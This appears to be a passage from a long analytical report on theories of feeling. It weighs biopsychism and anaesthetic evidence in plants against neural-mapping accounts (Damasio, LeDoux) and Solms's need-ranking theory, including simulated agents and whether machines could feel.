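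Thompson says the anaesthetic argument would work for all life only if anaesthetics also affected bacteria and always acted specifically on sentience. The second requirement fails. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, distinguish the drugs' effects on nervous systems from their general effects, which occur in organisms from bacteria to humans. The general effects include changes to ion channels, and the drugs also disrupt microtubules, the fine tubes that help to give a cell its structure. Such effects would be enough to stop a plant from responding. When anaesthetics make people lose consciousness, there is a more specific effect, in which neurons in certain brain areas stop coordinating their activity, although some stay active. Plants have no neurons, so this cannot happen in them. Draguhn and colleagues add that a plant's chemical reaction to an antidepressant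 would not lead us to conclude that the plant had been depressed.

An even simpler case supports them. As Pavlovič recounts, two researchers showed in 1984 that the drugs' potency as anaesthetics also predicts their effect on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They used the isolated protein, with no membrane or cell around it, and nobody thinks that an enzyme loses consciousness.

The drugs also don't all affect plants as they affect people. Ketamine, which anaesthetizes people, did not stop flytraps from closing. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that leaves patients awake, immobilized *Mimosa* but not the flytrap. If anaesthetics worked on plants by removing feeling, it would be odd for a drug that leaves people awake to immobilize one plant while a drug that makes them unconscious fails to immobilize another. The differences make sense if each drug acts on particular molecules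 and plants have only some of them. For example, plants lack two of the building blocks that let ketamine attach to its human receptor.

Baluška and Ken Yokawa answered Draguhn and colleagues in a paper also called *Anaesthetics and plants*. They accept that anaesthetics affect many proteins, but argue that this is no reason to exclude plants from research on how the drugs work. That is fair, and Pavlovič's review shows how much such research can reveal about plants. But their argument does not justify inferring that plants feel. Baluška and Yokawa say only that one could *hypothesise* that plants lose awareness too.

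*The CBC theory* also asks why plants would make anaesthetics when wounded if they had no pain to relieve. Plants do produce ethylene and divinyl ether under stress. But ethylene is a hormone that regulates growth and ageing throughout a plant's life, and Draguhn and colleagues connect divinyl ether with resistance to disease. Other plant drugs seem to be for use on animals. Robinson and colleagues explain that poppies, for instance, keep morphine in separate vessels that break when an animal bites them, and the morphine sedates the animal. Baluška has been more cautious elsewhere. Botany One's *Anaesthetic blocks trap closure and wounding response in Venus flytraps* quotes a study he co-wrote: "We do not claim that plants feel pain."

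The anaesthetic argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that life and sentience always go together. An anaesthetized plant is still alive, so if ether has removed its sentience, something can be alive without being sentient. Reber and Baluška can avoid this by saying that the plant keeps its *capacity* to feel, as a sleeping person does. But then we cannot use the drug to find out whether a plant has that capacity.

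### Feeling cells in a feeling body

A human body contains trillions of living cells. If every living cell feels, we need to know how their feelings relate to the hunger or pain of the whole person. Panpsychists face a similar difficulty, the *combination problem*, in explaining how the feelings of tiny particles could add up to a person's experience.

Biopsychists have one advantage over panpsychists, who have to say why feeling should belong to a dog, and not to half the dog or to the dog and its basket together. Thompson suggests that autopoiesis could supply the answer, because an organism produces its own boundary and so marks itself off from everything else. This works well for a bacterium, but it yields too many individuals in an animal, since each cell produces its own membrane and the animal has a boundary too.

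Reber and Baluška accept that both the cells and the animal feel. They hold that each cell keeps its own sentience and also contributes to the larger sentience of the animal, but that the animal does not experience the states of its individual cells. They compare this to implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of what they have learned, and the pattern then influences what they consciously do. Thompson is reminded of Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea only because every wave affects us, though we could not pick out the sound of any single wave.

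Robinson and colleagues report the common objection that a nervous system could not carry out unconscious processes, such as reflexes, if every nerve cell were conscious. But if a person does not share the feelings of individual cells, a reflex can be unconscious for the person even while the cells involved feel a good deal.

The comparison with the sea is less helpful in explaining how a person's feelings arise. Leibniz's listener on the shore already had a mind, and the sounds of the waves combined in that listener's hearing. A theory that starts with cells has to explain how the person's mind arises at all. Slight feelings in many cells would not be enough, just as a crowd of people who each have a slight headache does not have one big headache.

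The theory must also explain why some cells contribute to what a person feels and others apparently do not. Pancreatic cells are as alive as brain cells, but a person doesn't feel them adjusting the insulin supply. Under a general anaesthetic, a patient's brain cells stay alive but the patient feels nothing. So whether a *person* feels depends on how certain neurons interact, not on whether the cells are alive, and a theorist who thinks feeling began with nervous systems would say the same. Even if cells are sentient, that does not help a homeostatic theory explain why people feel thirst but not their blood pressure.

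### Which comes first, the theory or the cases?

These arguments fail, but that does not prove that only animals feel. Thompson tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems in his book *Mind in Life* (2007), but by 2022 he no longer found his reasons compelling. One reason was that unconscious regulation in the body is hard to make sense of if even cells are conscious. He later objected that this reasoning confuses feeling with being able to think about one's feelings, and that it also confuses cells that live alone with cells that belong to a body.

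Zoopsychists usually appeal to something special about nervous systems. Electrical excitability does not set nervous systems apart, because bacteria, paramecia and plant cells are excitable too. Brains do have large-scale patterns of electrical activity that change between waking and sleep, and plants and bacteria have nothing comparable. But a biopsychist can accept that these patterns matter to feeling in animals and still deny that other organisms need them to feel.

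Thompson thinks this dispute is circular, a point he credits to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. To find out whether a slime mould feels, we need a theory of what feeling requires. Suppose that on one theory it requires a brain, and on another only a metabolism. We can't choose between them by checking known cases such as people, because both theories correctly imply that people feel. They differ on slime moulds, so we would already have to know whether slime moulds feel in order to choose the right theory.

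Ginsburg and Jablonka try to avoid this problem by listing capacities that most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness, and then looking for an ability that requires them all. They propose an advanced, open-ended form of associative learning. Thompson replies that scientists may agree that these capacities accompany consciousness in people without agreeing that they constitute it. A biopsychist, who thinks feeling is much more widespread than these capacities, will reject the list at the outset.

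The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith came close to accepting biopsychism. In *Metazoa* (2020) he argues that sentience comes in degrees, so that what goes on inside an animal can be more or less like experience. This raises the question of whether plants also have some degree of sentience, and even bacteria, which he thinks have a minimal kind of cognition. He calls this his biggest recurring uncertainty in writing the book. He finally decides against extending sentience that far because, when he considers how bacteria behave and the mechanisms behind it, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture".

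Thompson readily sees feeling in the same organisms. He remembers Margulis showing him her films of microbes while she argued that they were sentient, and says this completely changed his perception of life. He admits that he can stop seeing feeling in them when he asks only what we need to explain their behaviour, but adds that he can do the same with animals.

Neither impression is strong evidence. People readily see fear and anger in cartoons of triangles chasing one another, so the look of a swimming microbe is a poor guide to whether it feels. Godfrey-Smith's judgement is slightly better supported, because he also considers the mechanisms behind what bacteria do. But knowing the mechanism would settle the matter only if we knew which mechanisms produce feeling, so we face the same circularity again.

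This circularity is less of a problem for people than for bacteria. Researchers can compare a person who is awake with the same person under anaesthetic, or a bodily variable that people feel with one they do not, without first deciding whether simpler organisms feel. Robinson and colleagues recommend starting from the simplest kind of human experience, finding what goes with it in the body and behaviour, and looking for the same signs in other species. This method can give good reason to think that a crow feels. Finding none of these signs in a bacterium, however, shows only that it does not feel in the way people do, and biopsychists do not claim that it does.

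Thompson concludes that the cases for biopsychism and zoopsychism are both inconclusive. That seems right if it means that no one has refuted either view. But a homeostatic theorist who uses biopsychism to answer the objection must also give a reason why all living things would feel. The candidates so far are Jonas's concern, the flexibility of cells and the effects of ether, and as far as anyone has shown, each can occur without feeling.

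### All organisms, or only organisms

Biopsychism has a stronger and a weaker version, and only the stronger one rules out sentience in nonliving machines. In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, a 2018 conference abstract, Thompson defines biopsychism as the thesis that all *and only* living systems are sentient. In his 2022 paper, he examines only the claim that all organisms are sentient. He explicitly sets aside whether artificial things could be sentient, including robots organized differently from organisms.

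The claim that all organisms feel does not settle whether machines such as thermostats do, just as "all dogs are mammals" does not settle whether cats are. A biopsychist who claims only this has explained why bacteria are not counterexamples to the homeostatic theory, but still needs a separate reason to deny that thermostats feel.

The claim that only organisms feel rules out feeling in thermostats and every other machine that is not alive. It does not depend on the claim that makes biopsychism controversial, which is that all organisms feel. In *Life–Mind Continuity*, Oest quotes a position that Godfrey-Smith formulated in 1994, on which anything with a mind is alive but not everything alive has a mind. Someone who held this position could deny that thermostats and computers feel without attributing feelings to bacteria.

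Reber and Baluška accept both parts. *The CBC theory* says that consciousness requires a boundary in the form of a cell membrane, structures throughout the cell that take in and assess information, and a memory that the cell can use. According to the paper, living cells meet these requirements and physical systems do not. It ridicules a rival theory for implying that a camera could become conscious when installed in a self-driving car. But such a car has a casing, sensors, a computer that combines their signals, and a memory. If the requirements describe what the parts do, the car seems to meet them, or at least come close. If the boundary has to be a cell membrane, the car fails, but then we need to know what a membrane of fat and protein contributes to feeling that a steel casing could not.

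Some people who think single cells are conscious also think machines could be. *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* suggests that any network as complex as the one formed by a cell's interacting molecules will be conscious, and that an artificial network with the same kind of structure probably would be too. On that view, a cell is conscious because of its organization, and being alive is only the usual way to acquire that organization.

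## Neural mapping as the restriction

A homeostatic theorist who does not believe that bacteria feel needs a condition for feeling that bacteria fail to meet. Antonio and Hanna Damasio require neural mapping, in which a nervous system maps the inside of the body, including how full the stomach is or how salty the blood is, and acts back on it. Bacteria and plants regulate themselves without a nervous system, so on this view they do not feel.

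### Sensing, minding and feeling

*Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* (Lundh, 2025) reviews the 2021 book in which Antonio Damasio describes three stages of evolution, called being, feeling and knowing. Organisms at the first stage sense and respond, and Damasio credits them with a "non-explicit" intelligence. This is a minimal notion of intelligence, since he thinks even viruses have a fraction of it. At the second stage, organisms with nervous systems feel their own interiors and form images of their surroundings, which he calls "minding". At the third stage, a creature experiences its body, feelings and images as its own.

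The book reserves the word "consciousness" for the third stage, but by 2024 the Damasios treated feelings as conscious from the start. This report defines affect as conscious feeling, so the later version is the one to test.

According to Damasio and Damasio, a bacterium does not represent the problem it is solving. They call its knowledge "covert" because it is hidden from the bacterium that benefits from it, and they suggest that its intelligence belongs more to the species than to the individual. This fits the receptor pathway of *E. coli*, which cannot detect whether a chemical benefits the cell.

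The distinction also lets Damasio explain why anaesthetics affect plants. Lundh reports that Damasio thinks the drugs suspend sensing, which plants, bacteria and people all do. People lose consciousness as well because their consciousness depends on sensing. A flytrap can therefore stop responding under ether without ever having had feelings.

### From the stomach to the brainstem

When someone eats far too much, the stomach wall stretches and sensory nerve endings in the wall respond. Other nerve fibres respond to acidity, glucose, temperature or damage.

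Many of these signals travel up the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut. About 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. Singer and Damasio think the vagus mainly carries signals about the normal working of the organs, while the spinal cord carries more urgent ones about pain and injury.

The vagal signals arrive at the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem, where they form an orderly map of the internal organs. Higher up, the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey also receive the signals from the spinal cord, so they can combine these with the vagal signals into a map of the whole body. The pathways then continue to the insula, a folded region of the cortex that maps the body again in finer detail.

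The brain then acts on the organs it has mapped. It can change the heart rate, slow the gut or release hormones, and sensory fibres carry signals about the results back to it. After an injury, it can produce pain and release chemicals that dull it. The Damasios think that feeling arises from this continuing exchange between body and brain.

Damasio thinks the brainstem's maps can support feeling without the insula, and there is good evidence that people can feel without it. One patient lost the insula on both sides to a viral infection of the brain and still felt pain, pleasure, hunger and thirst. Damage to the rear of the upper brainstem often causes coma, whereas damage to the front can leave a person almost completely paralysed but fully conscious. The coma is weaker evidence for Damasio's view, because the same region helps to keep the rest of the brain awake, so damage there could abolish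 feeling even if feeling arises elsewhere in the brain. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, give the cortex an extensive role in recognizing internal states.

### Bare fibres and open borders

Many nerve fibres have a fatty coating called myelin, which insulates them and speeds up their signals. About 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus have no myelin, and the rest have little. Bare and thinly coated fibres carry signals at up to about 8 metres per second, compared with 14 to 60 in the well-insulated fibres that serve touch.

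Singer and Damasio argue that these fibres are slower but have more contact with the body. In *volume transmission*, chemicals released by nearby tissue drift to receptors along a bare fibre and shift its voltage. The shift may be too weak to fire the fibre but still alter the effect of its next impulse. Fibres packed closely together may also influence one another through their electric fields, which is called *ephaptic coupling*. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that researchers have yet to confirm this in the interoceptive system.

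Some parts of the brain also lack the usual barrier between blood and brain. These include the region that detects salt in the blood and the area postrema, which can therefore detect poisons and make a person vomit.

The Damasios call this mixing of neural and bodily signals "co-mingling", and in 2024 they named it as the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. They also stress that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body it maps. The brain can change what it registers in the body, for example by slowing a racing heart, whereas looking at a tree does not change the tree.

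### How the condition sorts the cases

The condition excludes thermostats, bacteria, plants and immune systems because they have no nervous system. People, dogs and octopuses meet it. This is a better result than requiring a backbone, which would exclude octopuses.

It is less clear whether jellyfish qualify, because they have a net of neurons but no brain. They do if any nervous system is enough, but probably don't if feeling requires a central map of the body. The Damasios often write as though the nervous system were what mattered. *Neurobiological emergentism* places the start of feeling later in evolution, calling the first animals with neurons only "presentient".

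The human gut is also a problem for the simpler version. The gut wall contains a large network of neurons, in close contact with the tissue it controls, that can keep food moving without the brain. If neurons and co-mingling were enough for feeling, the gut might have feelings of its own. The Damasios can avoid this by requiring a map of the whole body, which would also exclude the rat's severed spinal cord.

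Even a map in the brainstem is not enough to produce a feeling. People do not normally feel their blood pressure, yet some of the signals about it travel up the vagus nerve to the nucleus tractus solitarius, where Singer and Damasio place the brain's first representation of the self. Damasio accepts that the brain can map and correct a bodily change that the person never feels. He suspects that whether a change is felt depends partly on how strong it is and how awake the person is.

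Mapping is therefore at most a necessary condition for feeling. This is enough to answer the overgeneration objection, because bacteria do not meet the condition, which is a reason to deny that they feel. But the theory still has to explain what makes some maps felt. Until it does, we cannot use it to show that anything other than a familiar animal feels.

### Why should a map be felt?

The Damasios argue that an organism must represent its situation to experience it, and that bacteria and plants can hardly do so. Whether this justifies the restriction depends on what counts as representing. If a pattern only has to correspond to something, bacteria qualify, because the number of methyl groups on the receptors of *E. coli* corresponds to the recent concentration of attractant.

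Such maps are also easy to build. A laptop maps its interior and acts on it when it measures its processor's temperature and its battery's charge, stores the readings, and slows itself down if it gets too hot. *SEAI*, a paper on an artificial system based on Damasio's theory, draws on a formal version of the theory in which a feeling is the sensing of a changed body state. By that definition the laptop has feelings, though the formal version treats such feelings as still unconscious.

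The Damasios want more than correspondence. They describe an organism as "literally *picturing*" its situation, which suggests a map laid out like the body, where neighbouring places stand for neighbouring body parts. But a robot's skin can have a grid of pressure sensors connected to a matching grid in memory, and nobody has explained why this layout should make the pressure hurt.

Co-mingling is a more promising reason because laptops lack it, but bacteria have it too. No barrier separates the signalling proteins of *E. coli* from the rest of the cell's chemistry, and their activity rises and falls by degrees. If close contact between signals and the body made signals felt, a bacterium would be a strong candidate for feeling.

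The Damasios could reply that co-mingling requires both a nervous system and a body, and that a bacterium has only a body. This excludes the bacterium, but the nervous system must then contribute something that the cell's own signals do not. The Damasios say it contributes a map. So neither co-mingling nor mapping alone justifies the restriction, and they need to explain why the combination does.

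Unmyelinated fibres are not a reliable sign of feeling either. Octopuses have no myelin, so their unmyelinated fibres carry visual signals as well as signals from the gut. In humans, the fibres that carry smell from the nose are also unmyelinated, though smell senses the outside world. The Damasios can say that unmyelinated fibres matter only when they carry signals from inside the body, but then the lack of myelin does not explain why those signals are felt.

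Co-mingling may also explain why hunger seems to be a condition of oneself and not an object one has noticed. Lundh illustrates this by saying that nobody feels tired and then discovers that they were wrong. Lundh suggests that feeling might emerge from nerves and body chemistry somewhat as water emerges from hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists can explain many of water's properties by the structure of its molecules, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why the activity of bare fibres should feel like hunger.

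Phantom pain complicates the idea that feelings are a mixture of nerve and flesh. A person can feel pain in a foot that a surgeon has removed, although the foot no longer sends any signals. The Damasios could reply that the cut nerves in the stump still send signals and that the rest of the body remains. That reply supports the claim that feeling needs some living body, but not the claim that there is little distance between a feeling and the thing felt.

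Singer and Damasio also argue that homeostatic feelings are spontaneously conscious because they could not otherwise guide adaptive responses. This assumes that an unfelt map could not guide those responses equally well.

### Do excitable cells feel?

In 2014 Norman Cook, Gil Carvalho and Antonio Damasio looked for the basis of feeling in the single neuron. They begin with *excitability*, a cell's ability to respond to a stimulus within milliseconds by opening channels that let positively charged ions rush in. Thompson reports that Cook calls the neuron's response to its surroundings "neuron-level sentience". The three propose that many neurons firing together produce the large-scale activity that accompanies consciousness.

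The three also defended the idea in *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, an open letter to the neuroscientist Christof Koch written with Harry Hunt and the neurologist Oliver Sacks. They say that metabolism, homeostasis or a boundary alone is unlikely to explain the origins of mind. They think the inrush of ions matters because it disturbs the cell's internal balance and signals possible danger, such as a torn membrane. An impulse changes the ionic content of a thin fibre by about 10 per cent but changes that of a squid's giant motor fibre far less, so they expect thin fibres to matter more to feeling.

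However, as Thompson objects, bacteria, amoebae and plant cells are excitable too. The letter had already conceded most of this, stating that animal cells are "not even unique in generating action potentials". It even attributes a kind of sentience to single-celled "animalcules", which a biopsychist would welcome.

The letter answers that neurons are unusually good at recruiting other excitable cells to drive behaviour, so the awareness of a whole animal would depend on coordination among billions of cells. On this view, a paramecium can't have an animal's kind of awareness, and a flytrap probably can't either. But the restriction is now coordination rather than excitability, and the theorist must say which kind of coordination produces feeling.

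Koch's published reply shows that coordinated activity in general is not enough for feeling. During a major epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons in the cortex fire in step, and the patient loses consciousness. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet losing it has no measurable effect on whether a person is conscious. These facts are a serious problem for the view that enough excitable cells firing together will feel, and they suggest that feeling depends on which cells fire and in what pattern.

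Koch also imagined a universe made of antimatter, in which the ions would carry the opposite charge and cells would work just as they do here. He concluded that the causal effect of the flow of ions matters, not the charge itself. This slightly favours a functional theory over one about particular materials. The imaginary cells would still have membranes with ions flowing through them, so the example does not show that a computer program could replace them.

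### LeDoux's circuits without feelings

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes much the same exchange between brain and organs as Damasio does. In *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book, Lundh (2026) points out that this description doesn't mention feelings such as hunger or thirst. LeDoux places the circuits that control the organs in a "neurobiological realm" that does not include feeling.

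LeDoux places feelings in a separate "conscious realm". In his account, the brain first represents the body, then represents it again in the mind, and a person can consciously experience some of the results. He calls the body "embrained", meaning that it affects the mind through the brain's representations of it. On this view, a map of the stomach could guide digestion while the animal felt nothing.

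LeDoux's account shows that two neuroscientists can largely agree about the nerves and still disagree about whether their activity is felt. Damasio's anatomy therefore does not settle the question, and he needs evidence that connects the nerve activity to feeling. LeDoux's description leaves feeling out, but that does not prove that the circuits work without it.

Some of that evidence comes from children born without a cerebral cortex, who behave as though they have feelings. If they do feel, feeling cannot depend on the prefrontal circuits to which LeDoux gives the main role. However, these children cannot describe their experiences, and LeDoux regards verbal reports as the best evidence of consciousness. He therefore puts little trust in the kind of evidence that would help Damasio most.

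Creatures that lack language are a problem for LeDoux's own account. He holds that a person must categorize a state as fear to feel fear, and Lundh notes that this implies infants and animals cannot feel it. Lundh asks whether someone must also label hunger or pain before feeling it. LeDoux allows that people can feel vaguely aroused or distressed before they label the feeling, and he speculates that all mammals may have simple feelings. These concessions make his view more believable, but they weaken his reason for denying that the neurobiological circuits could support such feelings.

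### Soft robots and living tissue

In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Damasio and Damasio ask whether artificially intelligent devices are conscious in some way and answer, "Not at all!" They say that feelings are about life and the struggle to keep an organism's exchanges with its surroundings within certain limits, and that none of this applies to current AI devices.

But Antonio Damasio had already helped to propose machines to which it might apply. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) suggest building robots that regulate their own condition to survive. They expect these robots to "exhibit equivalents to feeling". According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, small injuries pose little threat to a metal robot, but a robot made of soft material with embedded sensors could detect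 a cut in its skin and start to repair it. A neural network would learn how events outside the robot affect its internal state.

The denial covers only current devices, so it is compatible with the proposal for future ones. Man and Damasio say that today's robots lack feelings because nobody has designed them to represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. The phrase "equivalents to feeling" could mean real feelings in a different material or only processes that do the same job. Elsewhere in the paper they discuss a robot "already capable of genuine feeling", which suggests that they take the first possibility seriously.

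The conflict with the anatomy is harder to resolve. A soft robot could map its body and be easy to injure without any co-mingling. Its skin would send signals to a processor along insulated wires, and chemicals in the skin would not alter them. The robot would therefore lack what the Damasios later called the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings.

Damasio's later work on artificial agents comes closer to a machine version of that feature. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues call an agent *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state changes how its sensors, decision-making or movements work. For example, a simulated agent might have to keep collecting some resource to stop its eyesight from deteriorating. Its bodily condition would then affect the machinery it perceives with, much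 as blood chemistry affects a bare nerve fibre. These ideas are set out for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and do not require living tissue. The researchers mainly aim to build agents that cope with new situations and care for others, so meeting their definition is not by itself evidence of feeling.

The mapping condition's implications for machines depend on how we read it. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) takes a functional reading, on which a computer program could in theory implement Damasio's whole model. If a system only has to represent its internal state and use that representation to correct the state, some robots already meet the condition. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger and describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis when it returns to its charger. The paper then asks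 what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that *feels bad* about it. A functional reading that requires only representation and correction cannot distinguish the two, so the vacuum cleaner replaces the thermostat as the counterexample.

A stricter functional reading would also require the slow, graded mixing of signals that the Damasios find in the interoceptive system. Singer and Damasio say that current AI captures this mixing poorly, but they describe new hardware that may do better, including memristive devices, whose response to a signal depends on earlier signals. They conclude only that "current technology" cannot reproduce the full complexity of the brain, so this reading excludes machines as they are currently built.

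Damasio's 2021 book supports a third reading, in which the living tissue itself matters. Lundh reports that Damasio calls it "bizarre" there to think that minds do not depend on the material that supports them. If feeling needs living nerve and flesh, no machine made only of silicon and rubber could feel, even in principle, and that includes Man and Damasio's robots. A device grown partly from living cells might still be capable of feeling.

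The tissue reading gives the clearest answer but has the least support. The Damasios' evidence concerns what tissue does, such as releasing chemicals that change how a nerve fibre fires. If only these effects matter, another material that produced them would also suffice, and engineers may eventually find one. The Damasios have not said what else about living tissue would matter.

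## Ranking several needs as the restriction

On Mark Solms's account, a system feels when it has several distinct needs, can act on only one of them at a time, and cannot be sure what to do about it. The system does not have to be made of living tissue. Regulating one variable, however well, does not feel like anything on this account. A thermostat regulates only one variable, so it does not have several needs to rank. Solms wrote in 2019 that he does not believe thermostats are conscious, or that all living creatures are.

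### Hunger, fatigue and a full bladder

A complex animal has to control its temperature, oxygen, water and energy separately, but it cannot act on every need at once, such as by eating and sleeping at the same time. It must therefore rank its needs, and the ranking keeps changing. Hunger may outweigh fatigue until the animal is tired enough. The ranking also depends on opportunity. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer whose bladder fills throughout a long lecture, but who feels the urge only at the end, when relief is possible, unless the need becomes too strong to ignore.

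Solms accepts that a very complicated set of fixed rules could rank an animal's needs in every predictable situation. He thinks feeling takes over in new situations that no rule covers, such as the burning building, and that the animal then feels only the need it has ranked first.

Restricting feeling to creatures that must rank several needs lets Solms explain why people feel some of the bodily states that their brains map and not others, which neural mapping leaves open. On this view, people don't normally feel their blood pressure because reflexes correct it, leaving them nothing to decide. Other cases fit less well. Someone can be hungry, cold and in pain at once, although Solms could reply that these feelings alternate very quickly. A hungry person standing at a full fridge knows what to do and still feels hungry. The worker in the tank of nitrogen also remains a difficulty.

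### Why needs do not add up

Solms and colleagues argue that an animal cannot treat its needs as amounts of a single thing. Suppose an animal in a burning building has reached 8 out of 10 on overheating and 8 out of 10 on suffocation. If the two were interchangeable, its total need would be 16 out of 20, and lowering either one would help. Moving away from the flames might cut its overheating to 2 while its suffocation rose to 10. The animal would then suffocate, even though its total need had fallen to 12.

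The animal must therefore track each need separately. Solms and colleagues argue that needs which cannot be added differ in kind, as weight and height do, and that a difference in kind is a difference in quality. They suggest that this might be the evolutionary basis of *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience.

An animal must still choose one action, so it has to compare its options by a single standard. Solms and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Their agent scores each plan with one number, called *expected free energy*, but it calculates that number from a model that keeps the needs separate. This is a fair reply, because a single number does not have to be a sum. Suppose one plan leaves overheating at 2 and suffocation at 10, and another brings both to 6. Both plans total 12. If the animal scores each plan by its worst need instead, the plans score 10 and 6, and it picks the second,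 which it can survive.

But tracking needs separately is easy, and many things that feel nothing do it. A car has separate gauges for fuel and oil because a full tank does not make up for a lack of oil. Nobody concludes that running out of oil feels different to the car from running out of fuel. If an animal feels both hunger and thirst, the argument gives a good reason why they should feel different, but it does not explain why either should feel like anything.

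Solms comes close to separating these two questions in *Engineering Consciousness*, a podcast interview by the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), which he advises. He says that goodness and badness for a system is "a single common currency" with no quality of its own, and that having several needs adds the quality. On that view, a system with one need would already have the goodness and badness, which is the part of affect that a theory of feeling most needs to explain. In 2019 he had said that simple homeostasis brings only a *potential* for valence, and that an organism need not feel the value until it has several needs to rank. On this earlier view, ranking would have to turn unfelt value into felt value, and the argument about adding needs does not show how it could.

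Solms and colleagues also argue from an old thought experiment about colour. If one person's experience of red were swapped for another's experience of green, nobody's behaviour would have to change. But if pleasure were swapped for pain, people would make choices that soon killed them. They infer that the character of a feeling matters to what it does. They concede that this shows only what a conscious affect must be like, not that the affect has to be conscious.

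### What the single number measures

Expected free energy comes from *active inference*, a theory on which a system acts and updates its model so as to make its observations match what it expects. Its expectations include its preferences, so an agent built to expect a full stomach treats an empty one as a kind of error. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, divide the score of a plan into two parts:

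expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* measures how far the plan's likely outcomes are from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* measures how little the agent's readings would reveal about its true state. The agent favours plans with low scores.

With two possible outcomes, let q be the probability of an outcome under the plan and p the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. Risk is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over both outcomes. Suppose the agent's preferences assign 0.9 to being full and 0.1 to being empty. A plan with an 80 per cent chance of a full stomach has a risk of 0.04, and a plan with a 20 per cent chance has a risk of 1.36. A plan that is certain to leave the stomach empty has a risk of 2.30, the highest possible.

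Solms sums up his theory by calling consciousness "felt uncertainty", and describes expected free energy as uncertainty about what an action will lead to. But in the example, the plan with the worst risk has an entirely certain outcome. This helps Solms account for a castaway who is desperately thirsty and knows that there is no water. It also means that a plan can score badly without any uncertainty in the ordinary sense, so the score cannot be what separates the unpredictable situations, where he thinks animals need feeling, from the predictable ones.

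### An agent that can be wrong about its own hunger

The agent that Solms and colleagues are building is meant to satisfy the theory's conditions. It has three needs, which it must meet using what it finds in a simulated world, and it has no direct access to its simulated body.

They call this separation a *Markov blanket*, the only set of states through which a system's inside and outside influence each other. One part of the software tracks the true state of the agent's body and surroundings. At each step, it passes the agent only a limited set of readings, and the agent sends back only an action. The agent therefore has to infer both how hungry it is and where the food is, and it can be wrong about either.

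The agent uses these readings to estimate its needs and the opportunities around it. It prioritizes the need that, if met, would most increase its confidence that it will survive. It follows a plan to meet that need and revises the plan if the results are unexpected. It handles the other needs with fixed routines.

Solms and colleagues think the blanket gives the agent a point of view, because the agent's estimate of its needs is its own and can differ from the facts. This is a very minimal kind of subjectivity. A phone estimates its battery charge from indirect measurements, and an old phone may switch off while the screen still shows 20 per cent. Its estimate of its own condition is then wrong, but few people would say that the phone has a point of view.

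In a technical note in their paper, they explain that the current agent's uncertainty is a property of its estimates and not something it observes. This raises a further difficulty, because Solms's theory is that an animal registers its uncertainty rising and falling, and that this registering is the feeling. An agent that is uncertain without registering it might lack what the theory identifies with feeling.

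### Zebrafish, cocaine and the place-preference test

In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose *hedonic place preference* as the single test that gives the best evidence that a non-human is conscious. Zebrafish learn to spend time at the end of the tank where food arrives, which might only be an inherited tendency to follow food. But they also come to prefer a place where they have received cocaine, morphine or nicotine. These drugs do not feed the fish, and the fish did not evolve to seek them out, so the natural explanation is that the fish like how the drugs feel.

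Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave in the same way. They would let it learn that certain signals go with meeting a need, then supply those signals in a place that does not meet the need. The agent should infer that it has found what it needs and keep going back. It would stop only when the real shortage grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

They do not think this would prove the agent feels anything, and they describe two unfeeling agents to explain why. One has perfect access to its own nutrition, so it notices at once that the place is useless and stops going. The other has a broken sensor that registers the drug as food. It keeps going back until it runs out of fuel, and so passes the test without any uncertainty or experience. Since an unfeeling agent can pass, they conclude that the crucial question is how the agent produces the behaviour.

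Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, reaches a similar conclusion from an agent he built. The version with affect-like control stayed cautious much longer after a simulated painful event than the version without it. He takes this to show that designers can produce the outward signs of consciousness on purpose, so evidence about mechanisms should accompany behavioural tests.

They are right about the test, but if we rely on mechanism, the program cannot help to confirm Solms's theory. Inspecting a program can establish that it has the mechanism he describes, but that is evidence of feeling only if his theory is already right about which mechanisms involve feeling. In the PRISM interview, Solms hopes that researchers will agree on a range of tests in advance, and says he would suspect he had taken a wrong turn if his agent had passed none of the important ones within three to five years. But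 failure would mainly show that his team had not built what it intended.

Better evidence could come from human volunteers. Solms's team is developing a virtual-reality version of the agent's world in which volunteers face similar choices and report how they feel. They have nothing serious at stake, but unlike the agent, they can say whether the need they prioritize is the one they feel.

### What the agents have done so far

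Solms and colleagues report no results from the place-preference test. They cite an earlier version of their design, described in *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025). The agent in that version moves around a grid of 100 squares looking for food, water and sleep. It dies if it goes 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. The locations of all three depend on the season, which the agent can see only from a hill in the middle of the grid. The season has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step.

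This agent is new in considering how much it would learn from each plan about where things are. In early trials it survived 8.2 per cent longer than its predecessor and 35 per cent longer than a comparison program based on reinforcement learning. These results show an advantage in learning but provide little evidence about felt need. The agent always had exact information about how long it had gone without each resource, so it could not have been mistaken about its own hunger. Hodson and colleagues mention uncertain needs only as a possibility for future work.

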